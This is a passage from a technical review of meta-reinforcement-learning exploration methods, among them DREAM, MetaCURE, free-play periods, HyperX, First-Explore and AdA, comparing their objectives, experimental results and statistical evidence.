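Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* that E-RL² could fail to explore even though exploring did not lower its score. They trace the failure to a circular dependence. Searching a kitchen for ingredients helps a robot only if it can cook, but it can learn to cook only once it has ingredients. At the start of training it can do neither. If it happens to search well and then cooks badly, the low return makes it less likely to search that way again, which leaves it even fewer chances to learn to cook.

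Their simplest illustration is a bandit with two one-step episodes. In the unscored episode, one of $A$ actions reveals the task, and the others reveal nothing. In the scored episode, only one action gives a reward of 1, and the task determines which. An untrained agent doesn't know how to use the revealed answer, so the revealing action looks no better to it than the others. The agent therefore takes that action mainly by chance. If it chooses at random with probability $\epsilon$, this happens about once in $A/\epsilon$ episodes, or once in 80 with 8 actions and $\epsilon=0.1$. Learning speeds up only after the agent has used the answer successfully often enough for the revealing action to look best.

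DREAM breaks the circle by training the two skills on different signals. Every training task has a label, and an encoder turns the label $\mu$ into a code, $z$. The exploitation policy receives $z$, so it can learn to cook before the exploration policy has learned to search. Together, the encoder and the exploitation policy maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(z;\mu)\big]-\lambda\,I(z;\mu),$$

where $V$ is the expected return, $I(z;\mu)$ measures how much the code reveals about the label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The penalty pushes the encoder to drop whatever doesn't help the exploitation policy. The location of the ingredients stays in the code, and the colour of the walls drops out. Liu and colleagues call this an information bottleneck.

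The exploration policy learns to recover the code. Let $f(\mu)$ be the code and $g_t$ the estimate of it that a decoder makes from the first $t$ steps of exploration. In the version that Liu and colleagues implemented, the exploration reward is

$$r^{\text{exp}}_t=\lVert f(\mu)-g_t\rVert^2-\lVert f(\mu)-g_{t+1}\rVert^2-c.$$

The reward is positive when a step reduces the error in the estimate by more than the small penalty $c$. Over a whole episode the intermediate errors cancel, so the total reward is the initial error minus the final error, minus $c$ for every step. A robot that looks into the same cupboard again learns nothing new, so its reward for that step is $-c$. In a new kitchen, which has no useful label, the exploitation policy receives the decoder's final estimate instead of the code. Liu and colleagues prove that the best solution to these separate objectives gets as much reward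 as an agent that knew the task from the start, provided that the exploring episode is long enough, the networks are expressive enough and the environment lets the agent recover from any mistake.

### What DREAM and its rivals learned

Each trial in the experiments had one unscored episode followed by one scored episode. In one grid world, four coloured buses lead to places near four possible goals, and the destinations differ from task to task. The agent loses 0.1 per step and earns 1 at the goal. DREAM learned to ride three of the buses in the unscored episode, work out the fourth destination by elimination, and take the right bus at once in the scored episode. In another version of the grid world, it learned to visit a map that showed all the destinations. After a million training steps, E-RL² just walked to the goal and earned only as much as an agent that does not explore. IMPORT, a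 method that also uses the labels in training, did the same.

In the cooking problem, each of three fridges held one of four ingredients, which makes 64 tasks, and the researchers held one out for testing. DREAM checked each fridge in the free episode and then fetched the right ingredients, with near-optimal returns even on the held-out task. E-RL² checked the fridges only some of the time, and its return was 3.8 times lower. The environment subtracts 0.1 for every step and 0.25 for picking up a wrong ingredient, and DREAM's explorer can find out what a fridge holds only by picking up the ingredient. The explorer's training reward left out both of these penalties and subtracted only the per-step penalty $c$, set at 0.01.

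In a three-dimensional world, the agent had to walk around a barrier to read a sign naming a colour. It received a reward of $+1$ for collecting the object of that colour and the requested shape, and $-1$ for collecting a wrong one. If the three colours are equally likely, guessing the colour earns $-1/3$ on average, so an agent that hasn't read the sign does better by avoiding the objects. The rival methods learned to avoid them and earned close to zero, while DREAM read the sign. A Stanford AI Lab blog post reports a version in which DREAM succeeded without observing any rewards while exploring, whereas its rivals failed even when they could observe them.

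Reading a sign is useful to the agent only for the information on it, whereas a dish it tries might also turn out well, so the sign is a stricter test. Thompson sampling fails this test because it guesses which task it is in and follows the best policy for that guess. An agent that already knows the colour has no reason to visit the sign, so an agent using Thompson sampling never visits it. Liu and colleagues calculated the best return that Thompson sampling could achieve in their problems and found it was below the optimum.

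Liu and colleagues report that DREAM's returns were 90% higher than those of earlier methods across the benchmarks. However, they designed the problems to need exploration that differs from exploitation, and each result averages only three training runs. DREAM also had task labels, unlike E-RL². The labels can't fully explain the gap, because IMPORT had them too and did worse than E-RL² in the cooking problem. E-RL²'s failure on these benchmarks doesn't contradict its success in Krazy World. The tasks differ, and Liu and colleagues trained all their agents with a form of Q-learning, while Stadie and colleagues used policy gradients. In Krazy World, an agent can also stumble on a goal before it has learned to use any information, which may make early training easier.

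### Do agents rewarded for information collect useless facts?

DREAM rewards its explorer only for information that the exploitation policy has found useful. MetaCURE, the method of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MetaCURE*, rewards any information that helps to identify the task. It trains two models to predict the next state and reward. One model knows which task it is in, and the other has only the agent's experience so far. The explorer's information reward is the difference between their prediction errors:

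$$r_{\text{int}}=L_{\text{experience}}-L_{\text{task}}.$$

The difference is large when knowing the task would have made the outcome easier to predict. For instance, if every household has a different favourite dish, the robot can learn a lot about which household this is by serving a dish and watching the reaction.

Such rewards might lead an agent to spend its time on irrelevant facts. In the standard example, the "noisy TV", an agent rewarded for surprise may watch random static forever because it can never predict the next image. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a navigation problem where one region filled a sensor with random noise. Late in training, the model given the task still had an average error of 1.312 there, because noise is unpredictable. The other model's error was about the same, so the information reward averaged only $-0.006$, and the agent stopped exploring the region.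 The reward protected less against such distractions early in training. The model given the task learned about three times as fast, so the difference between the two models' errors mostly reflected the other model's errors, and the reward resembled plain curiosity.

Subtracting the two errors removes noise, but not facts that are predictable and useless. Liu and colleagues added grey buses to their grid world, which never helped the agent reach a goal. Where a grey bus goes is fixed within a task, so a model given the task can predict it, while a model without that information cannot. Under the formula above, the agent would earn an information reward for riding a grey bus for the first time. Liu and colleagues raise this objection against several methods that predict an environment's dynamics, including one by Zhang and colleagues.

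DREAM's bottleneck is designed to deal with such cases. Without it, DREAM rode the grey buses, which it otherwise ignored, ran out of time for the coloured ones and earned low returns. In the problems without distractions, removing the bottleneck made little difference. The worry is therefore justified for agents that earn reward for information about the task in general, but much less so when later reward determines which information counts.

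MetaCURE nonetheless did well on the problems that Zhang and colleagues chose. In six simulated control problems with sparse rewards, they scored agents only on the return from the last episode, and MetaCURE clearly outperformed RL², E-RL², VariBAD, MAML and others. In one problem, a walking robot had to match an unknown target speed. MetaCURE tried the range of possible speeds in its first episode and held the right one in its second. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the information reward.

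The final comparison leaves out reward from exploring episodes, but MetaCURE's explorer does train on some of it. Its full reward is

$$r_{\text{exploration}}=r_{\text{int}}+\lambda r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the environment reward and $\lambda$, here, is a positive weight. On a problem with a simulated cheetah, adding the environment reward improved the results, and Zhang and colleagues explain that rewards carry information about the task. The addition also puts a price on exploring. If two actions are equally informative, the explorer earns more by choosing the one with the higher environment reward. Someone who knew only that MetaCURE's exploring episodes were unscored at evaluation would miss this.

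### Free play

Gwern's *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents* proposes starting each episode with a free period of $n$ steps in which the reward is always zero, after which the normal reward function takes over. The agent gets no bonus for novelty or information. Ordinary training credits its actions in the free period for the reward they lead to later. A warehouse robot trained this way might shake and stretch its arm for a few minutes after start-up to learn how that particular arm behaves, and then begin work.

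The argument for the proposal is that early penalties suppress exploration. Gwern's main example is Dactyl, a robot hand that starts each episode holding a Rubik's cube and gets a large penalty for dropping it. The controller might learn a lot about the hand by stretching and shaking it, but any such movement would drop the cube. Training therefore favours caution, and the agent learns only what it can while rotating the cube. Soccer robots face the same pressure because a robot that stops to practise a few kicks falls behind its opponent.

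The argument is plausible as a claim about what training tends to find, and the RL² agents that stopped at one goal in Krazy World are consistent with it. But early penalties need not suppress exploration in an agent that plans well. In the four-episode maze of the previous section, the best agent visited the same goals whether or not the first two episodes counted. Liu and colleagues' results with E-RL² also suggest that removing the penalties may not be enough. Free play still depends on crediting exploration for the reward it leads to later, so an agent that can't yet use what it learns may get stuck in the same way.

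Gwern writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has tried leaving the opening steps of an episode unscored. E-RL² had already tried a version of this in 2018 that left whole episodes unscored. Suppose a robot breaks some plates while exploring. A new episode puts the plates back on the shelf and the robot back at its charging point, but if only the opening steps are unscored, the broken plates are still on the floor when scoring starts.

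This matters for irreversible harm, for which Gwern considers four responses:

- *Leave the environment as it is.* If Dactyl drops the cube during free play, it can't rotate the cube afterwards, and the later penalty teaches it to be careful. It can still explore up to the point of real danger.
- *Reset the environment after free play.* The agent can then try anything, but only a simulator can undo all the damage.
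- *Signal the free period.* An extra input tells the agent whether the current step is free. Designers could train it with long free periods in simulation and allow short ones, or none, on a real robot.
- *Randomise the length.* The agent has to infer from the rewards whether it is in a free period, and can take greater risks as it becomes more certain.

For the last option, Gwern suggests giving half of all episodes no free period and drawing its length in the other half from a distribution that favours short periods. He estimates that most free periods would last about 3% of an episode, or roughly ten seconds of a five-minute soccer game.

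If the environment is not reset before scoring starts, some exploratory actions can lower later reward even though their immediate reward is zero. For example, an agent that breaks a plate while exploring has one fewer plate when scoring starts. The agent still has no reason to avoid damage that doesn't lower later reward, such as a scratch on a counter. If the environment were reset, the agent would have no reason to avoid breaking plates either.

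If the length of the exploration phase is random, the agent can't be sure how much scored reward an action gives up. Suppose it thinks the current step counts with probability $p$. An action that gives up an expected 0.4 of environment reward then gives up $0.4p$ of expected scored reward, which is 0.04 when $p=0.1$ and 0.36 when $p=0.9$. The agent can work out $p$ from its rewards only if a normal step would usually bring some reward. A robot chef that earns nothing until it serves dinner would see zeros whether or not the steps counted, so it would need a separate signal that scoring had started.

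### Learned pure exploration

In research on pure exploration, the agent's only aim is to find the right answer. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) studies tasks in which an agent chooses what to observe and then names the hypothesis it believes is correct. One example is finding the best arm of a bandit. Another resembles a guessing game, in which the agent identifies a hidden label by asking questions that reveal it indirectly.

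Their system, ICPE, trains Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on many such tasks. The network takes in the history of observations and produces the next query and a predicted answer. Its weights stay fixed in a new task, so it adapts only through the history, much as RL² adapts through its memory. Russo and colleagues conclude that Transformers are a practical choice for this kind of sequential testing. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) extends the problem to continuous sets of choices.

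### Exploration without a price

The methods differ in what trains the agent to explore and in whether the reward it meets on the way makes any difference.

| Method | What reinforces exploring actions | Effect of environment reward met while exploring |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | No direct credit for gathering useful data | Shapes the update |
| E-MAML | Return after the update | Shapes the update |
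| E-RL² | Reward in later scored episodes | Input to the network only |
| DREAM | Information the exploitation policy can use, minus a charge per step | At most an input |
| MetaCURE | Information about the task, plus some environment reward | Raises or lowers the explorer's reward |
| Free play | Reward after the free period | Set to zero, though lasting damage can lower later reward |

E-RL² gives the clearest evidence that later reward can shape exploration. Its training includes no reward for information and doesn't count reward from the unscored episodes, so if it learns to test unfamiliar tiles systematically, the learning signal must come from the scored episodes. Some of the behaviour may still carry over from the scored episodes, since the same network acts in both. Exploration alone is weaker evidence in DREAM and MetaCURE, because their designers reward the explorer directly for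 information. DREAM's choice of buses is informative, though, because it depends on what the exploitation policy needs.

None of this shows how much reward an agent would give up for information. If a trap in the four-episode maze takes away 5 instead of 1, and treasures are still worth $+1$, the first visit to an unknown goal loses 3.2 on average. The treasure it may find still adds only 0.9 on average over the three remaining episodes. When every episode is scored, the best agent therefore stays away. When the first episode isn't scored, the best agent makes the visit, and would do so even if a trap took away 500. Both agents would make that visit in the original maze, so an observer watching them there could not tell which one responds to the penalty.

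An agent trained with an unscored exploration phase may later give up reward for information without having learned to weigh the loss. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, DREAM can also run in settings where every episode counts. It ignores the rewards of the first episode, explores, and tries to make up the loss afterwards, which the post says "works surprisingly well". In the maze with the larger trap penalties, an agent that explored this way and then returned to any treasure it found would lose 2.3 on average over the trial.

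## What do agents do when every reward counts?

When every episode counts, an agent has to make up any reward it loses by exploring. RL² and VariBAD learn to explore when doing so loses no reward. Norman and Clune trained RL² on ten-armed bandits in which no arm looked better than the others at the start. It averaged 117.9 over 100 pulls, compared with 116.1 for UCB and 122.7 for Thompson sampling. In dark rooms with treasures but no traps, VariBAD earned 9.6 over ten episodes and kept moving around the room. Neither method rewards the agent for gathering information, so the environment reward was enough to teach it to explore. The results are different when the first attempt at something unknown is likely to lose reward.

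### How training can remove exploration

Norman and Clune report that these methods fail in tasks with two properties. The best policy has to give up immediate reward to explore, and exploring raises the total only if the agent then makes reliable use of what it finds. They explain the failure in four steps:

1. At the start of training the agent acts at random, so it can't reliably use what it finds. A robot chef might discover a sharp knife on the first evening and pick up a blunt one on the second.
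2. Exploring therefore lowers the agent's total reward. The search delayed the first dinner and didn't improve the second.
3. Training makes actions rarer when they lead to lower totals, so the agent explores less.
4. An agent that has stopped exploring finds nothing it could use, so it never gets the practice that would make exploring worthwhile.

Liu and colleagues found a similar circular problem in E-RL², where early rewards don't count. An agent that couldn't yet use information had no reason to look for it. Counting every reward also gives such an agent a reason to avoid looking.

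The earlier calculation for the maze also works for other tasks. Suppose that trying something unknown costs $c$ on average, that $n$ episodes remain, and that each good use of the finding gains $g$ on average. Exploring then pays only if the fraction $q$ of those episodes in which the agent makes good use of the finding satisfies

$$q>\frac{c}{ng}.$$

| Task | Cost of the first try, $c$ | Episodes left, $n$ | Gain per good use, $g$ | Required $q$ |
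|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a sure arm that pays 0.5 | 0.5 | 99 | about 0.2 | about 0.03 |
| Dark room with trap limit $\rho=-4$ | 1 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Maze with three goals | 0.4 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.44 |

The figures for the room and the maze are repeated from earlier. The bandit row is an estimate based on the task's design and ignores noise in the payoffs. After trying an unknown arm, the agent can keep it if it pays more than the sure arm and otherwise return to the sure arm. This choice is worth about 0.2 per pull on average.

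The bandit's threshold is very low, since three good uses in 99 pulls would make up for the reward lost on the first try. But an untrained agent's actions hardly depend on what it has found, so its $q$ is close to 0, and exploring lowers its total reward if it gives up any reward at all. Whether the agent keeps exploring probably depends on whether it first learns to use its findings or to stop exploring. Stopping is likely to be easier to learn, because an agent can pull the same arm every time without using its memory, whereas returning to the best arm so far requires it to remember how much reward each arm gave.

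This outcome is not optimal under the objective. With $K=0$, the Bayes-optimal policy explores in all three tasks despite the early loss. The trained agents fall short of that policy because training improves them in small steps, and the first steps move them away from it.

### A bandit, a dark room and a maze

The agent gets 100 pulls on the ten-armed bandit described earlier, which has one sure arm and nine unknown ones. The unknown arms' rewards vary from pull to pull. When the sure arm gives a reward of 0.5, some other arm is better in about 96% of bandits, so an agent that never looks for it usually misses a lot of reward.

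Four of the five RL² agents that Norman and Clune trained on this version pulled only the sure arm and earned exactly 50. The average over all five was 56.1, so the remaining agent earned about 80. When the sure arm paid 0, RL² averaged 117.9. The two versions are otherwise the same, and any sequence of pulls earns at least as much when the sure arm pays 0.5. RL² therefore earned less than half as much on the more generous version. This is the clearest evidence for their explanation because it compares the same method on both versions.

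The dark rooms are grids of nine by nine squares with eight hidden objects. The agent starts each episode in the middle, takes nine steps and observes only its own coordinates. When it steps on an object, it collects the object's value, which is negative for traps. It can collect each object once per episode, and a trial has ten episodes. Norman and Clune changed the lower limit $\rho$ on the objects' values to make traps worse or to remove them. They chose the limits so that visiting a new object increased total reward on average only if the agent could return to good objects more than one, two or three times.

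The maze has the same rewards as the earlier four-episode maze, but the agent also has to learn to navigate it. It can turn left, turn right or move forward. It receives 15 readings, each giving the distance to the nearest wall in one direction and whether a goal lies that way.

The table gives the average total reward per trial in each task. First-Explore is Norman and Clune's own method. HyperX extends VariBAD by giving the agent a bonus for exploring during training.

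| Task | Average reward of the first try | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, sure arm pays 0 | 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Bandit, sure arm pays 0.5 | 0, or 0.5 less than the sure arm | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Dark room, $\rho=0$ | +1 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Dark room, $\rho=-2\sqrt2$ | −0.41 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
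| Dark room, $\rho=-2\sqrt3$ | −0.73 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Dark room, $\rho=-4$ | −1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Maze | −0.4 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the rooms with $\rho=-4$, RL² and VariBAD rarely moved. An agent that acts at random earns −5.5 there, so learning to stand still is a large improvement, and an agent can make it without learning anything about the particular room. In the maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot and earned exactly 0 in every evaluation of all five training runs. Spinning was also an improvement, since random actions earn −0.23. An agent that had failed to learn would have scored about as badly as a random one, so these agents had learned to avoid the goals, as the third step of the explanation predicts.

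Milder traps did not improve the rival methods' results much. With $\rho=-2\sqrt2$, a first visit becomes worthwhile once an agent uses about one in nine of its chances to return, yet RL² earned less than a tenth of First-Explore's total. The next easier setting in the table is $\rho=0$, where stepping on an unknown object gains reward at once. The experiments therefore don't show how small a loss of reward is enough to stop an agent from exploring.

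There is no version of the maze in which agents can explore without losing reward, so the maze results alone can't separate the effect of that loss from the difficulty of navigating. First-Explore did learn to navigate the maze, scoring 0.47 against an optimum of at most 0.64, but it also used a different network and training method.

### Can a temporary bonus break the circle?

One possible remedy is to pay an agent for exploring early in training and then to withdraw the payment. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, do this with HyperX. At each step of training, the agent's reward is

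$$r_t+\lambda_h\,r^{\text{hyper}}_t+\lambda_e\,r^{\text{error}}_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the environment reward and the weights $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_e$ shrink as training goes on. At the end, the agent is supposed to maximise only the environment reward.

The bonus $r^{\text{hyper}}$ rewards unfamiliar combinations of a place and a belief. A cupboard that the robot knows well can earn the bonus again once the robot has worked out whose kitchen it is in. To measure unfamiliarity, HyperX trains one network to copy the outputs of another, whose random weights never change. The copying error is larger for new combinations than for ones the agent has often met, so HyperX uses it as the bonus.

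This works only if the agent's beliefs are informative, which they aren't early in training. The second bonus, $r^{\text{error}}$, is the error of VariBAD's prediction network on the latest state and reward. It draws the agent to places where its beliefs are still unreliable, which provides the data to improve them.

In the dark rooms with $\rho=-4$, HyperX's reward rose slowly throughout training. Norman and Clune attribute the rise to the fading bonus rather than to the agent learning to explore well. While the bonus was high, the agent wandered into traps, mostly on squares it had already visited. As the bonus faded, it moved less and lost less reward. Reward also rose slowly to just below zero when they ran HyperX for ten times as long or a tenth as long, because the bonus fades over the whole run whatever its length.

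RL² and VariBAD settled near zero almost immediately in these rooms. Norman and Clune therefore stopped the rival methods after 10 hours there and in the maze, while First-Explore trained for 50 hours in the rooms and 75 in the maze. In the bandit, RL² was still improving after 10 hours, so they trained it for 40 hours and First-Explore for 20. The shorter runs probably don't explain the gap, because the agents had stopped improving. But a finite run can't establish the stronger claim that these methods fail however long they train.

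In other tasks, HyperX can learn to give up reward for information. In one of Zintgraf and colleagues' experiments, a treasure lies somewhere on a circle of tall grass, and the agent has a single episode of 100 steps to find it. The agent loses a little reward with each step until it reaches the treasure, and loses more for each step on the mountain inside the circle. From the mountain top, it can see the treasure's coordinates. Climbing first and then walking straight to the treasure earns more reward on average than searching the grass. HyperX learned to climb in all ten training runs, while RL² and VariBAD always learned to search the grass.

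The agent learned the climb in two stages. When it first discovered the mountain top, it stayed there because the high prediction error gave it a high bonus, and its environment reward fell. It learned to use what it saw only later. The agent learned the climb in about 70% of runs with the error bonus alone, and in none with the novelty bonus alone.

Another of their tasks has three goals, worth 1, 10 and 100 per step, which unlock one after another. Each step spent away from an available goal gives a reward of −0.1. VariBAD found the first goal and stayed there, collecting 1 per step. Searching for the next goal would have lowered its reward by 1.1 per step. HyperX found all three goals in an experiment with three training runs.

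These results weaken Norman and Clune's claim to have found a previously unrecognised problem. Zintgraf and colleagues had already written that existing methods can fail when exploring brings short-term penalties. Norman and Clune add an account of how training removes exploration, and they give examples in which a fading bonus doesn't prevent this loss.

The mountain may be easier than the dark room because the information is easier to use. An agent at the top sees the treasure's coordinates and can act on them in the same episode. In the dark room, it has to remember which squares had treasure and return to them in later episodes. The bonus can lead an agent to a treasure, but unless the agent learns to return before the bonus fades, exploring still loses more reward to traps than it gains. On the mountain, climbing earned more than the alternative by the time the bonus had faded, so the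 environment reward alone could keep the agent climbing.

A further experiment suggests that accurate beliefs about the task are not enough either. A simulated cheetah had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards, but the rewards revealed the right direction only after it had gone some distance in either direction. Zintgraf and colleagues gave one agent the exact probability of each task at every step. It still averaged only −3.0 without the novelty bonus, compared with 824 with it. Training can reinforce a useful way of exploring only if the agent tries it often enough for its benefits to show.

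### First-Explore separates the two jobs

Norman and Clune avoid the circle by training one policy to explore and another to exploit. The two share a Transformer and differ only in its last layer. In each training trial, the exploring policy plays an episode, and then the exploiting policy plays one with access to a record of everything the exploring policy has seen so far. The exploiting episode isn't added to this record. The two policies alternate this way until the trial ends.

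The network learns by imitating its own successes. An exploring episode counts as a success if the exploiting policy then beats its best return so far, while an exploiting episode only has to match that return. In the maze, finding a treasure while exploring lets the exploiting policy earn 1 instead of 0, so training makes such exploring episodes more likely. If the exploring policy hits a trap, the −1 doesn't count against it. The network can therefore keep exploring while the exploiting policy is still unreliable, which removes the third step of the failure.

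After training, the two policies take turns only once. For a trial of $n$ episodes, the explorer plays the first $k$, and the exploiting policy plays the rest. Norman and Clune choose

$$k^*=\arg\max_k\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}G(\tau_i^{\text{explore}})+\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}G(\tau_i^{\text{exploit}})\Big]$$

by trying different values of $k$ on newly drawn tasks, with no further training. In the dark rooms with $\rho=-4$, the explorer got two of the ten episodes. In the bandit, the average reward per pull jumped from near zero to near the optimum after about ten pulls. The best $k$ differed between training runs, because it depends on how good the two policies have become.

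In the maze, First-Explore's cumulative reward falls at first and then rises well above zero. Neither policy learned to accept the early loss for the sake of the later gain, although the reward curve looks like a deliberate trade-off. The exploring policy's own reward played no part in its training, and the exploiting policy learned to maximize reward in a single episode. Norman and Clune weighed the early loss against the later gain only when they chose $k$.

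In the earlier variant of the maze where a trap subtracts 5 from the reward, the Bayes-optimal agent stays away from unknown goals, but First-Explore's explorer would have no reason to avoid them. The search for $k$ could reduce the lost reward by giving the explorer fewer episodes, but it couldn't make the explorer more careful within an episode. The explorer also has no reason to choose the action that loses less reward when two actions are equally informative.

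First-Explore also can't adjust how long it explores based on what it finds, because it switches to exploiting after a fixed number of episodes. In the maze, the best policy tries a second goal only if the first was a trap, and averages 0.64. An agent that always explores for one episode and then exploits averages at most $-0.4+3\times0.3=0.5$. If it always tries two different goals before exploiting, it averages only $-0.8+2\times0.51=0.22$. First-Explore's 0.47 is therefore close to the maximum with one exploring episode. Norman and Clune suggest that later versions could learn when to switch.

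They also compare the result in the dark rooms with that of a simpler plan, exploring perfectly in the first episode and then returning only to the treasures found there. That plan earns at most 1.78. First-Explore averaged 2.0 by exploring twice. But the median of its five training runs was 1.8, so its advantage over the simpler plan is small.

Another weakness is that the explorer learns only to improve the next exploiting episode, not to prepare for further exploring. Norman and Clune give the example of someone with four days to explore a plain, starting from its centre each morning. On the first day, walking outwards in a spiral covers as much new ground as searching one quarter of the plain. But the spiral leaves the remaining ground further away, so the walker has to cross familiar land on the following days. Searching a new quarter each day avoids this. First-Explore's training doesn't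 favour either choice for the first day.

### Why the explorer could be dangerous

Norman and Clune warn that First-Explore could be unsafe outside simulations. In their example, a robot chef trying a new recipe in someone's home might damage the kitchen or endanger people, even though the environment gives negative rewards for doing so. The exploiting policy learns from these negative rewards to avoid unsafe actions, but they have little effect on the exploring policy.

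As a remedy, they propose training the explorer to raise later returns while also avoiding safety risks. Training would then penalize the robot for dangerous experiments but not for a late dinner. They expect that such an agent might even explore a new kitchen more safely than a standard RL agent, since it would already have learned which kinds of action tend to be dangerous.

### How strong is the comparison?

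First-Explore's margin over the other methods has several possible causes. First-Explore differs from RL² in its network and its use of imitation, as well as in its objective. It also did better in the easy versions, for example with 11.1 against VariBAD's 9.6 in the rooms without traps, so some of its advantage has nothing to do with the reward lost by exploring. Comparing how each of the other methods did in the easy and hard versions gives better evidence that this loss matters.

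Norman and Clune set up and tuned the rival methods themselves. They used the official code for VariBAD and HyperX, and in the bandit they searched for good settings separately for each value of the sure arm, an advantage that First-Explore didn't get. In the dark rooms they kept the default settings for grid worlds, since the changes they tried didn't help. These are reasonable precautions, though a specialist in one of the rival methods might have found better settings.

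Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit results because both did very poorly despite tuning, even when the sure arm gave a reward of 0. They suspect that the methods struggle with a large, continuous range of possible tasks because both were designed for small sets, such as a goal in one of 25 places. So in the bandit, the reward lost by exploring can't be what held these two methods back, and only RL² provides evidence about the effect of that loss.

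Each result also rests on only five training runs per method. Norman and Clune report p-values below $10^{-5}$ from Mann–Whitney tests, which compare the rankings of two groups of results. With five runs in each group, the smallest two-sided p-value an exact test can produce is $2/252$, or about 0.008. Their tests must have counted something other than training runs, but Norman and Clune don't specify what. If they counted test environments, the p-values would indicate how reliably these particular agents differ, but not how often a newly trained agent would fail. Still, the results were consistent across runs. Neither RL² nor VariBAD earned any reward in any of its maze runs, and four of the five RL² runs in the bandit ended in the same place.

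### Does AdA give up reward in its first episode?

The tasks above are small. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) describes AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, a much larger system that also trains on every reward. AdA acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world where hidden rules determine what happens when objects meet. In one task, it has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. Bringing the right pair of objects together produces the cube, but a wrong pair destroys the ingredients.

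AdA typically tries combinations in its first episodes, finds one that works and then carries it out faster. Bauer and colleagues trained it on trials of one to six episodes and told it how many remained. (They call a single attempt a trial and the whole series an episode, the reverse of the usage here.) Its training counts the rewards of all episodes, but the reported scores come from the last one, so a loss in the earlier episodes would not show up in them.

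Norman and Clune write that AdA may struggle to forgo reward, because its creators, Bauer and colleagues, noted that it always maximised the return of the current episode. Their finding is more limited. On 1,000 held-out tasks, they compared AdA's score in one-episode trials with its score in the first episode of eight-episode trials. If AdA explored more when it had longer to benefit, its first-episode score should have been lower in the longer trials. The two sets of scores were almost identical.

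This could mean that AdA gives up no first-episode reward in either case, or that it explores just as much when there is no later episode to benefit. Another of their results makes the second explanation less likely. They trained an agent only on one-episode trials, which gave it no reason to explore for later episodes, and it scored about the same as AdA when both had a single episode. So AdA doesn't seem to give up a noticeable amount of first-episode reward, although this doesn't prove that it earns as much as possible.

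Bauer and colleagues suggest that AdA's behaviour may be the best possible for these tasks, or that their training may have failed to teach it to give up reward in order to explore. They point out that AdA learned from the rewards of every episode, not just the last, and that its discount factor gave later rewards less weight. Both could have discouraged it from giving up reward early on.

The design of some XLand tasks makes the first explanation plausible. In one, the object the agent needs is behind one of two large blocks at opposite ends of the world, and the agent has time to reach only one. In another, holding one of three spheres produces the object it needs, and again it can reach only one in time. The agent's best chance of earning a reward in the first episode is to pick one, and that is also how it learns where to go next. The best first move is the same whether one episode remains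 or eight, so even a Bayes-optimal agent would earn the same first-episode score in both cases.

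## Does a poor early score show that reward was traded for information?

AdA's first-episode scores showed no sign that it had traded reward for information. Many other agents start badly in a new task and then improve. They may be giving up early reward to gain information, but they may also start badly because they know too little to do better, because they act at random or on a guess, or because they copy another learner.

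In the four-episode maze, several of these causes produce similar scores. The table gives the average reward per episode for four agents, using the same payoffs as before and assuming perfect navigation.

| Agent | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy when every episode counts | −0.40 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Short-sighted agent that has to touch a goal | −0.40 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
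| Agent that visits one goal by chance, then acts short-sightedly | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Thompson sampling | −0.26 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Only the best policy accepts an early loss because of what it expects to gain later. The short-sighted agent in the second row plays a version of the maze in which it can't avoid the goals. An untried goal loses 0.4 on average and a known trap loses 1, so an untried goal is always its best immediate choice until it finds a treasure. It sacrifices nothing, yet its first two scores match the best policy's. The agent in the third row uses Thompson sampling, which guesses where the treasures are and acts on the guess, so it gives up 0.4 only by accident. An agent that had learned to copy the best policy would match its scores exactly.

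### Exploration without a bonus

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) argue that an agent can learn to explore from an objective with no incentive for exploring. They call such an objective greedy, but in most of their experiments it includes reward from later episodes, so the agent isn't short-sighted. They expected exploration to need three things: tasks that repeat, a memory that spans episodes, and training that credits an action for reward in later episodes. They removed each in turn.

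Their agent is Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the future reward that follows each action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. The training data came from random actions, not the agent's own choices. After each episode the task ended with probability $1/n$, so it lasted $n$ episodes on average. The agent's memory was a window of the most recent actions, observations and rewards, measured in tokens. One discount factor applied within episodes and another between them.

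The bandit has three arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1, and an episode is a single pull. The gridworld is a version of Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. Reaching the goal after $t$ steps gives a reward of $1/t$. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is the average for an agent that acts at random and 1 is the average for an agent that knows the task.

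| Setting | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| n = 30, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| n = 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| n = 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| n = 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |
| No credit across episodes | little change | 0.408 |

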